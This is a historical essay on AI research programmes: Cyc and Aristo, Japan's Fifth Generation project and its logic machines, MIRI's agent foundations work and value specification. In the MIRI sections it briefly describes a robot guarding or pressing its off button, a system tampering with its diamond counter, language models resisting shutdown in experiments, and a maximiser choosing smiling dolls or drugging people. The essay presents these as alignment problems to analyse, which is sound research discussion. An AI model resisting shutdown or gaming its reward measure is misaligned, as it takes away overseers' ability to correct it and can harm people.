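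Lenat was right that people rarely write common sense down, but what they do write is usually consistent with it. Characters in stories wake up before they have breakfast, for example, so a model can learn that people have to be awake to eat, one of the facts Lenat's team entered by hand. In the same way, it can learn a fair amount about what people want and approve of.

None of this shows that language models reason as people do, and Clark and colleagues don't claim that Aristo does. When asked roughly how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, Aristo found several sentences that gave the time as 27.3 days, but chose 365 days over 30. It also scored only 6 percent on a simple test of counting objects, though it hadn't been trained on such questions. Its successors are far more capable, but a high score still doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

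Project Halo's systems were easier to check because they could build an explanation from the steps that had led to the answer. However, Cycorp's explanations sometimes ran to more than 16 pages, and the professors complained that the explanations took too long to get to the point. Aristo's exam questions gave no marks for explanations. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues reported that models that chose the right noun in a Winograd schema often could not pick the correct reason for that choice from a list.

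## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the bet on logic in hardware

Cyc's builders could rewrite their software when their first representation language proved too weak. The engineers of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project had less freedom because they built computers around their chosen language. The project prioritized fast logical inference, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded it from 1982 until early 1993. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

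### Why inference came first

By the late 1970s Japan's computer industry had largely caught up with its foreign competitors, and MITI wanted a national project that would produce something original. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account of the planning by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre. A committee held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. It discussed scientific supercomputers, better workstations, large databases and distributed systems, and settled on computers that would process knowledge by logical inference, using many processors in parallel.

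MITI and the computer manufacturers then set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, and the manufacturers supplied researchers. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the kernel function of future knowledge processing, and logic programming as the kernel language. The processors would execute this language, and programmers would write everything else in it.

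The project's reasoning was roughly that programs that use knowledge spend their time drawing inferences, and that ambitious applications would need far more inferences than conventional computers could manage. Because a logic program states what follows from what but mostly leaves open the order of the steps, many processors should be able to share the work. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis".

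People could already write knowledge-based programs, but ICOT thought really powerful ones would require new machines. Feigenbaum had identified acquiring knowledge as the bottleneck, and people would still have to write the rules however fast the inference engine was. ICOT also studied knowledge bases, but the plan's numerical targets were for processors and speed.

### Three lines of Prolog

ICOT started with Prolog, a logic programming language that French and British researchers had developed in the early 1970s. Here is a complete Prolog program about a family:

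```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

Suppose a Prolog program contains two facts, that Hana is Ken's parent and that Ken is Yui's parent. Its rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Hana's grandchild by typing `grandparent(hana, Who)`, Prolog takes three steps to answer.

1. It matches the question to the left side of the rule, which makes X Hana. It replaces the question with two new goals, `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, Who)`.
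2. It matches `parent(hana, Y)` to the fact about Hana and Ken, so Y is Ken.
3. The remaining goal is now `parent(ken, Who)`. It matches the fact about Ken and Yui, so the answer is Yui.

Each step is one logical inference, in which Prolog matches a goal to a line of the program and replaces the goal with that line's conditions, if it has any. Even ordinary operations consist of such steps. Joining a list of 100 items to another list, for example, takes 101 inferences.

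*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) explains that logic programmers could measure a computer's performance in inferences per second instead of calculations per second. The unit is rough, because long expressions take more work to match than short ones. The Fifth Generation plan called for a prototype with 1,000 processors and a speed of between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second.

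Such speed extends a search only slightly when the possibilities multiply at each step. If they multiply by ten, a machine that is a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Kazunori Ueda, who designed ICOT's main programming language, wrote in *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (1989) that other researchers' success with a cleverer search method was a reminder to think about algorithms before resorting to parallel hardware.

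### How Prolog became KL1

During the first three years, ICOT developed the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-user workstation comparable to the Lisp machines that American companies were selling to AI researchers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *MELCOM PSI*, the PSI's hardware directly executed a logic programming language called KL0, and Mitsubishi Electric began selling a commercial version in 1986. ICOT wrote the machine's operating system in an extended form of Prolog.

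The next step was to make many processors work together, but Prolog made this difficult. Suppose Hana also has a daughter, Mai, who has no children, and the program lists her before Ken. Prolog tries Mai, finds no grandchild, goes back and tries Ken. This *backtracking* also lets it list all of Hana's grandchildren.

Backtracking works well as long as nothing outside the program depends on the abandoned attempt. If a program has sent a taxi to Mai's house, it can withdraw its conclusions about Mai but can't undo sending the taxi. An operating system constantly faces this problem because it deals with disks, screens and users while other programs are running. A program can explore several possible proofs but can interact with the real world in only one of them, and Ueda considered this the fundamental reason for giving up multiple answers.

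His language, Guarded Horn Clauses, therefore works differently. Many goals run at once and communicate through shared variables. Each rule has a *guard*, a condition that a goal must meet before it can use the rule. A goal waits until it has enough information to satisfy a guard, then commits to that rule and discards the alternatives. In the example, a program that commits to Mai will fail to find Yui unless the programmer has written out the search through Hana's children. The program's conclusions still follow logically from its rules, but it can miss others that also follow.

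ICOT built its kernel language, KL1, on Guarded Horn Clauses. Furukawa called their invention the most important achievement for the project's success, and they made parallel programming manageable. They also weakened the original argument for logic. ICOT had wanted a language in which people could state what they know and leave the machine to work out what follows, but KL1 programmers had to organise much of that work themselves. Years later, in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, Ueda wrote that many people saw little connection between languages of this kind and the rest of logic programming.

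Other groups kept Prolog's search and had the system find work to do in parallel, for example by trying Mai on one processor and Ken on another. Ueda accepted that this might work well on small and medium-sized machines. He thought large ones would need parallel algorithms for many kinds of problems, more than a few specialists could invent, so ordinary programmers had to learn to think about parallelism.

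### What the evaluators found

From 1989 ICOT concentrated on its parallel inference machines, or PIMs. It built five models to compare designs, all of which ran KL1. AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes as between 16 and 512 processors.

In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign researchers to judge the results at a closed workshop. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the guests as scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. One of them, Ehud Shapiro (1992), had developed a concurrent version of Prolog while visiting ICOT ten years earlier. He called the speakers the "Logic Programming Mafia". Speaker after speaker urged the two MITI officials present to keep ICOT open, and Shapiro compared the event to psychological warfare against them. Because the guests were hardly neutral, their reservations are better evidence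 than their praise.

In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success. He was particularly impressed that ICOT had written a whole operating system of about 133,000 lines in a language derived from logic, since most computer scientists had thought logic too slow and unsuitable for such work. He also wrote that the project's economic impact was "probably close to zero", though he thought it too early to judge basic research by that standard. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a European laboratory with similar aims, considered the scientific success beyond dispute. He had never believed in the more ambitious parts of the plan, but he had expected some "actual use" of the technology and found little.

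| Plan | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | About 150 million | Feigenbaum |
| About 1,000 processors | Up to 512 | AIST |
| A logic language linking hardware and software | KL1, which ran on all the PIMs | Bibel |
| Ten years | Eleven | Kahaner |
| Systems suited to the main computer applications of the 1990s | Demonstrations, with little real use | Shapiro, Gallaire |

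*Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's description of the machines, gives a higher speed of about 250 million inferences per second for a full set of 512 processors. This seems to be the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, whereas Feigenbaum and colleagues give a measured figure in a later survey of the project. By either figure, the project reached the lower end of its target.

The demonstrations included programs for legal reasoning, proving theorems and analysing genetic data. Alain Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought they were of high quality but didn't show what ICOT's system added, because people had built similar ones on ordinary computers. Shapiro likewise thought the demonstrations proved logic programming practical but didn't prove it superior. He blamed this partly on a lack of time, but mainly on ICOT having developed the applications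 in an artificial setting, without people who needed them. Gallaire suggested ICOT try a payroll system next and compare its costs with those of a conventional one.

Some of the disappointment came from confusion about what the project had promised. Bibel says the project's first report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public mistook this vision for the final targets. MITI contributed to the misunderstanding, since a grand vision attracts more money and attention than a target number of inferences per second.

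### Cheaper processors and a different kind of AI

While ICOT was designing special processors, manufacturers of general-purpose processors were improving theirs every year and selling far more of them. Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that critics could call the institute's attempt to leapfrog these processors naive. Bibel still expected specialised logic machines to win eventually, but conceded that by the time one was ready, general-purpose machines might be fast enough to make up for not being specialised.

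The special hardware, built to run the project's programming language, also limited the use of its software. When MITI offered to give away ICOT's programs in 1992, hardly anybody outside the project had a machine that could run the larger ones properly. The evaluators urged ICOT to make the programs work on standard computers, and it spent a two-year follow-on project doing so.

The manufacturers whose engineers had built the machines lost interest too. Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute this to a lack of applications that customers found effective and to reliance on a non-mainstream language.

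ICOT had hoped that fast inference over knowledge bases would produce computers that could understand language and reason about specialised subjects. Much later, neural networks came to do a large part of this by learning from data, without a logic language or a hand-written knowledge base. They also need enormous numbers of processors working in parallel, so the committee was right about parallelism. But these processors mostly multiply numbers, and chip makers still advertise calculations per second, the measure that inferences per second was meant to replace.

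### Could a review have changed the plan?

A small research group can often drop a wrong method within a few months. This would have been harder for ICOT, which by 1992 had about 200 researchers, according to Michard (1992), many of them from companies that were also building its machines. The parts of the project also depended on one another. The engineers needed a settled language before they could design processors for it, and the application programmers needed working processors and an operating system. The most important test, whether anyone could do something useful with the result, therefore came last.

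National prestige added to the pressure. Shapiro had reported in 1982 that one aim of the project was to refute accusations that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. If ICOT had switched to standard American processors halfway through, it could hardly have presented the result as a new Japanese kind of computer.

MITI allowed for changes of plan. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT was to plan each of the three stages in detail at the end of the previous one, and the budget would depend on what it had achieved. MITI also had to negotiate the money with the Ministry of Finance every year. These arrangements left room for substantial changes, including the move from Prolog to KL1 and an extra year at the end. But ICOT kept meeting its technical goals, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object without also asking whether those goals were still worth meeting.

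A review could have answered that question for the hardware. ICOT could have run the same programs on a PSI and on commercial workstations of similar price, and repeated the comparison every year to see which was improving faster. It already had half the figures, since Furukawa reports that its sequential processors quadrupled in speed every three years. Yet in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), when the project was almost over, Keith Clark, a British pioneer of concurrent logic programming, was still asking for a comparison with standard hardware. He also wondered whether ICOT had needed to build five machines.

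The project's last good opportunity to change course was probably in 1988, when ICOT had a working parallel prototype and the core of its software, and MITI had not yet spent the final ¥25 billion or so. The project could have moved KL1 to commercial computers then and put more of the money into applications. This might have cost little. In 1992 Shapiro proposed that ICOT give some 50 outside research groups ¥10 million a year each to try its software on problems they cared about. The total of ¥500 million a year was about 7 percent of MITI's average annual spending on the project from 1989 to 1991.

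The choice of logic is harder to fault. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven (1992) argues that the committee had no alternative at the time, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". Even that estimate was optimistic, as their decisive public successes came in the 2010s. No reviewer in the 1980s could have advised MITI to build large language models. But the lack of a better foundation for AI did not justify building special processors for logic, and the committee had discussed several other projects that didn't require it to pick a foundation.

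Treleaven also read the plans for MITI's next programme and found that replacing "Logic" with "Neural Networks" throughout the Fifth Generation plan would make the two plans almost identical. He meant this as praise for the original plan. It also suggests that MITI was betting on a different technology in the same way.

Gallaire and Bibel defended ICOT's persistence. Gallaire recommended that any new research centre stick to one type of technology, especially when people know little about it, because work on one problem then helps researchers understand others. KL1 is evidence for his advice, since the language, the operating system and the machines all improved by being developed together. The advice is less convincing for hardware, because the rest of the industry was moving quickly and ICOT could have bought the results.

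### Software and people

In *GLP* (2026), Shapiro says that concurrent logic programming went out of fashion when the project ended but that its central ideas survived elsewhere. He considers Erlang, a language whose processes share no memory and communicate by sending messages, perhaps its closest descendant. Erlang keeps the lightweight processes and pattern matching but drops the logical variables through which KL1's processes communicated. Carl Hewitt, McDermott's critic, had long favoured direct messages, and in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) he argues that ICOT misjudged their importance. He was defending his own rival model, but Erlang's use of messages lends some support to his view.

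Shapiro is now trying to revive the parts that Erlang left out. He thinks concurrent logic languages failed to spread partly because most programmers found them too difficult, and he has Anthropic's Claude write the programs. A learned system may therefore help bring back a kind of programming that ICOT once expected to be the basis of AI.

According to a June 1992 *New York Times* article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, American companies founded the consortium MCC in response to the Japanese project. MCC paid for the first decade of Cyc, an American project on common sense, so Japan's bet on fast inference indirectly helped to fund Cyc.

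The evaluators agreed most readily that the project had trained researchers well. Bibel wrote that hundreds of young Japanese researchers had learned the latest computer science at ICOT or through its links with companies and universities. Tick, who had worked beside them, described engineers from rival companies cooperating, using electronic mail and publishing abroad, all unusual in Japanese corporate research in the early 1980s. Several became professors. Tick added that the manufacturers could presumably have gained the same experience in processor design by building a more conventional machine.

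## MIRI's agent foundations and the case for theory before engineering

ICOT chose a method of building AI and then designed computers for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, looked for problems that would matter whichever method turned out to work. According to MIRI (2024), its founders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what researchers now call alignment.

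MIRI's main work from 2013 was *agent foundations*, mathematical research on what it means for a system embedded in the world to reason, decide and keep its goals. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the programme. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on the programme's main problems.

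### A computer the size of Jupiter

In a 2015 MIRI post, Nate Soares explained how the institute chose these problems. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. What code should the programmer write?

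Soares could answer this kind of question for some tasks. One example is an indestructible box that asks questions and scores the answers. The computer can treat every program up to a certain length as a guess about how the box works. It discards the guesses that don't fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and picks the answers they predict will score best. This method would work, but it would be extremely slow.

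The diamond task supplies no external score, so the computer would have to identify carbon atoms in each of its hypotheses about the world, and keep identifying them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. If the programmer installed a diamond counter and rewarded high readings, the computer's easiest plan might be to tamper with the counter. Nobody knew how to write the program. Soares concluded that researchers lacked understanding rather than computing power, and that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power is probably not ready to design a practical approximation.

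MIRI's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move has to follow from the position on the board. He was right about the hidden person. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon refuted the rest of his argument by describing how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best move. No computer can finish that search, but programmers built practical chess programs from the same ideas decades later. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

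They thought engineers might well build powerful AI without such a theory, using methods nobody properly understood, and this worried them. They claimed that "certain theoretical insights" had to come first if the result was to be safe. In the terms used earlier, this is a strategic ordering claim, and the success of machine learning does not refute it.

Soares and Fallenstein use a 2002 experiment to illustrate why building a system and testing it may not be enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. A smarter system could find stranger solutions, and its mistakes might be impossible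 to reverse.

Weld and Etzioni wrote in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein quote them but worry that society would instead accept unsafe agents.

### Four small problems

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone may know that a program prints the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing the digit. Probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. People and computers with limited time need a different rule for assigning probabilities.

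*Decision theory* asks which action is best. Suppose a program plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so defecting always scores higher, with 5 points instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Both programs then defect and get 1 point. But the copies must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 1 point each, and the program should cooperate. The case gets harder if the opponent runs the same method in another programming language, or makes the same move only 98 percent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general account of what would follow if a program did something other than what it actually does.

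Reasoning about a smarter successor matters if an AI system designs its own replacement. The system can't check every choice the successor will make, because a system that could predict all those choices would already be as smart. It has to rely on a general argument, perhaps that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a machine that acts only on what it can prove can't establish that a successor using the same rules is sound.

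A *corrigible* system willingly lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job and none if somebody presses its off button first. It has a reason to guard the button. If its designers offer 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the button itself. They could instead use utility indifference, which gives the robot exactly as many points for shutdown as it would otherwise have expected. The robot then gains nothing by causing or preventing the press, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and Fallenstein considered the technique a partial solution.

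The agenda also covered how a machine could learn what people value.

These puzzles looked remote from any AI system anyone was building. MIRI responded with *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither Newton's physics nor calculus. Alfonso thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and steering along the way. Beth, a mathematician, is working out how fast to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. She knows nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon, but she studies the problem because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy, so failing to solve it shows that something basic is missing.

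The dialogue explains the purpose of the puzzles well, but it is weak evidence that they were the right ones. Readers know that the same laws govern cannonballs and rockets, but MIRI's critics doubted that one theory covers both a program playing against its copy and a large neural network. Beth herself admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions will matter.

### Logical induction

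MIRI's main result concerned logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and keeps revising those probabilities while a slower process produces proofs.

"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning in terms of an imaginary stock market, where each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

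1. Each day the reasoner names a price for every share. A price of 50 cents means that it considers the statement 50 percent likely, and it will buy or sell at that price.
2. Traders respond to the prices. A trader can follow any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means without the calculation growing explosively as the days go by.
3. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow forever.
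4. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit it.

Suppose the statements are of the form "the nth digit of π is 7", for digits too far along for any trader to calculate in time. If a reasoner always prices a share in such a statement at 30 cents, a trader can sell it a share in each one, collect 30 cents every time, and pay out a dollar about once in ten. The trader makes an average of 20 cents a share, and its total profit grows without limit. The reasoner can prevent this only by moving its prices towards 10 cents, so a logical inductor learns to give each of these statements a probability of about 10 percent.

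This relaxes the requirement in an older argument for ordinary probability theory, which holds that a rational person's beliefs should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. A bookmaker with unlimited time could beat anyone who hadn't already worked out all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues ask only that the reasoner withstand bookmakers who also have limited time.

This one requirement implies that a logical inductor's probabilities converge and become consistent with one another in the limit. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns this early, often before it could run the program on each input. It also learns what its own current probabilities are while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that logical inductors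 "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". That is relevant to the successor problem, although trusting one's own later beliefs is easier than trusting a different machine.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices that none of them can exploit, which takes far too much computation for practical use. Most of its guarantees concern the long run, with weak bounds on how long that might be, so it could be badly wrong about any particular statement for a very long time. It also doesn't select what to reason about.

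That isn't a failure by the standard of the chess analogy, since Shannon's perfect player was impractical too, and almost half a century passed before a computer beat the world champion. But practical chess programs search through possible moves, as Shannon's did. Language models can make sensible guesses about mathematical statements they haven't proved, and their developers didn't achieve this by approximating a logical inductor.

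### Dewey's 10 percent

Some readers doubted from the start that theory should come before engineering. One commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* argued that safety and capability have to "co-evolve" and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, wrote the most careful outside assessment. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant. Dewey considered logical uncertainty, decision theory, reasoning about successors, and how an agent should model a world that contains it. He left out corrigibility and value learning, which Open Philanthropy's technical advisers found more promising. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the research and ended up with a simple one. The case was that if people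 don't understand how an AI system should reason, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaints about existing theories. But he gave only about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10 percent after allowing for the alternatives.

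Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. The best-developed description of this kind was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an agent that learns and acts with unlimited computing power, and it seemed to have had little practical use. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he thought this supported a much weaker case than MIRI's.

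Few AI researchers were enthusiastic either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and the reviews suggested that the work would do little to reduce the risk compared with other research. Dewey thought MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia probably didn't explain the lack of enthusiasm, because the reviewers had mostly understood the papers and some had found parts of them impressive.

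He also thought it would be better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from the researcher Paul Christiano. Such a system would need only a rough model of human judgement, good enough to predict that people don't want it to kill them, and it could ask about the rest.

Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect a literally proven-safe program, or think that every bug would lead to disaster. He worried about early decisions that look minor and are very hard to undo. His example was the way the C programming language marks the end of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security holes. He thought AIXI had made little difference because it combined ideas the field already used, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were fairer examples of useful theory. He also said that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system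 that reasons about the real world will face it, so understanding it should help with many failures at once rather than prevent one specific failure.

Dewey found this last point confusing, since Soares had also said that MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee. The reply also made the programme harder to assess, because if a result is meant to help with everything a little, no single success or failure is strong evidence of its value. Dewey had suggested a test that MIRI could have tried in 2017, which was to apply this kind of theory to an existing AI system and see whether it helped.

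So far, Dewey's doubts about using agent foundations directly look justified. Developers train today's leading models on human text and human judgements, and agent foundations has had no obvious part in their design. But Dewey did not want the research to stop, because few other people would do it and he thought a 10 percent chance was worth some money. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

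### From theory to software to policy

MIRI had already started to hedge in 2016, when it announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and planned to spend about half its research time on it.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a programme that involved much more engineering. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas and looked for a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks. From 2018 they kept most new results private by default, partly for fear of helping others build dangerous systems, so outsiders cannot judge how good the work was. In December 2020 Soares announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

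That verdict applied to the 2017 programme, not to agent foundations, which a small team at MIRI continued. It is still relevant to the case for theory first, because a group that knew the theory as well as anyone had tried to turn its understanding into software and given up after about three years.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented from the new priorities in a footnote, arguing that research was still where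 MIRI had an advantage over others.

Later that year MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE to fund several of the former members, but it raised fairly little, and most of them had to look for grants individually. In 2025 and 2026 the field has consisted of scattered researchers without a large institution. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is looking for a theory of agents general enough to cover both bacteria and people. Aran Nayebi, whose 2025 work on side effects came up earlier, studies corrigibility at Carnegie Mellon University. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also puts theory first, but it studies how to explain trained neural networks, so its work is related to agent foundations more than part of it.

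### Was it another Cyc?

Some commentators think MIRI repeated Lenat's mistake. One programmer, who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s, wrote on LessWrong in late 2025 that MIRI's papers had a "Cyc smell". He meant that they seemed to treat alignment as a mathematical problem with a neat solution, much as Cyc's builders had expected intelligence to have a logical core that people could write down.

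MIRI's leaders reject the comparison with symbolic AI. In 2008, Yudkowsky called Cyc a waste of Lenat's life. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the symbolic techniques of the 1950s to the 1990s "misguided" and says they failed for fairly obvious reasons. It also considers today's neural networks a dead end for alignment, however capable they become. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* jokes about the comparison when Alfonso accuses Beth of believing in "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" because she keeps talking about cannons.

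The confusion is understandable, because many of MIRI's model agents did nothing but prove theorems. Scott Garrabrant, who led much of the later research, explained that MIRI used these agents because it could prove things about them. He did not expect real AI to look like that. MIRI's theorems could still be true of other agents even if it was wrong about which ones to study, whereas Cyc's assertions were meant to be part of the finished machine and were of little use to anyone who didn't want a system like Cyc.

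MIRI's claim also differed from Lenat's. Lenat said that machines could not learn much until people had written down common sense, and language models refuted this. Soares and Fallenstein expected that people might build superintelligence without their theory. Refuting them in the same way would require building a reliably aligned, smarter-than-human system without the theory, which nobody has done.

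Even so, the comparison partly holds. Both projects chose a foundation before anyone knew what would be built on it, and both went years without a test that could have shown they should stop. Lenat's arguments hardly changed when neural networks started to succeed. In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier made a similar complaint about MIRI. She wrote that Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks for years, and that when they succeeded, MIRI reached the same conclusions about a completely different technology. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the technology, because any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to align.

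That reply is fair about the danger but less convincing as a defence of the research programme. Soares had said that MIRI's solutions would be useful whatever the design of future AI. The problems MIRI identified have proved more relevant to the designs that have appeared since than its solutions have. Researchers have seen language models resist shutdown in experiments, so corrigibility is now a practical concern, and people who work on it use MIRI's word for it. But developers have not adopted utility indifference or anything else from the agenda as a standard remedy.

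### Why MIRI stopped

Nobody has established or refuted the claim that some theory of this kind must come before safe superintelligence. Soares's argument about the Jupiter-sized computer supports the claim less than it seemed to in 2015, because engineers have since built systems that write software and hold conversations without first working out how an ideal agent should do either. People can evidently make a practical system without Shannon's kind of insight, but we don't yet know whether they can make a safe one that way.

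The study of trained models has overtaken agent foundations as a plan for alignment research. Most alignment researchers now work on these models, which they can test today, and many expect to learn what they need from them.

MIRI's own explanation is mainly that time ran out. Its 2024 announcement says that technical research is unlikely to produce results in time unless policy slows AI down. This explanation is consistent with how small the programme always was. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the course of a decade, and so few people could easily have missed something. A commenter on the 2024 announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people anywhere had tried an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them had similar assumptions.

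But lack of time can't be the whole explanation. MIRI was campaigning for a halt that would give researchers decades, and slow theoretical work would be most valuable during a long halt. One LessWrong user asked why MIRI wouldn't then at least sponsor the team it was letting go. A MIRI staff member answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

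## Specifying human values, from written rules to learned judgement

One part of MIRI's agenda closely resembles knowledge engineering. Soares and Fallenstein devoted one of its three main technical sections to *value specification*, the problem of giving a machine an explicit, usable standard of which outcomes people consider good. MYCIN's builders had to get a physician's knowledge of infections into a program, and specifying values requires doing the same with what people care about, which is at least as hard to put into words.

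### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that uses a small time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so its owner has to describe the outcome in physical terms.

Suppose the owner's elderly mother is in a burning building, and he can't go in because he uses a wheelchair. He shows the device a photograph of her and tells it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which moves her further from the centre, as he specified.

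He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. If he rules that out too, the walls might crumble so that she is no longer inside a building, or a rescue worker might carry out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky compares adding these patches to building an expert system for arithmetic by entering each sum separately, such as 15 plus 15 is 30 and 15 plus 16 is 31.

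A longer list of ways to die wouldn't be enough either, because the owner also wants his mother to come out unburned and preferably not terrified. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but might not accept a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a complete description of someone's values would be finite but very long, a view known as the *complexity of value*.

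The argument depends on how powerful the Outcome Pump is. If it could only make a fire engine arrive sooner, "further from the centre of the building" would be a good instruction. The details missing from that instruction matter because the device can bring about futures its owner would never have considered.

### Learning values like learning cats

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) makes the same point about a 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a more intelligent system to produce as much of it as possible. Soares objected that the second system would do best by making huge numbers of cheap mechanical figures that look happy. Hibbard later accepted that this was a flaw.

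The score counts happy-looking figures but ignores their size and whether they feel anything. Seventy tonnes of matter is enough for 1,000 adults weighing 70 kilograms each, or for 700,000 smiling dolls weighing 100 grams each. A system that maximises the count will choose the dolls. If its designers forbid dolls, it will choose the option with the next-highest score, which might be drugging people.

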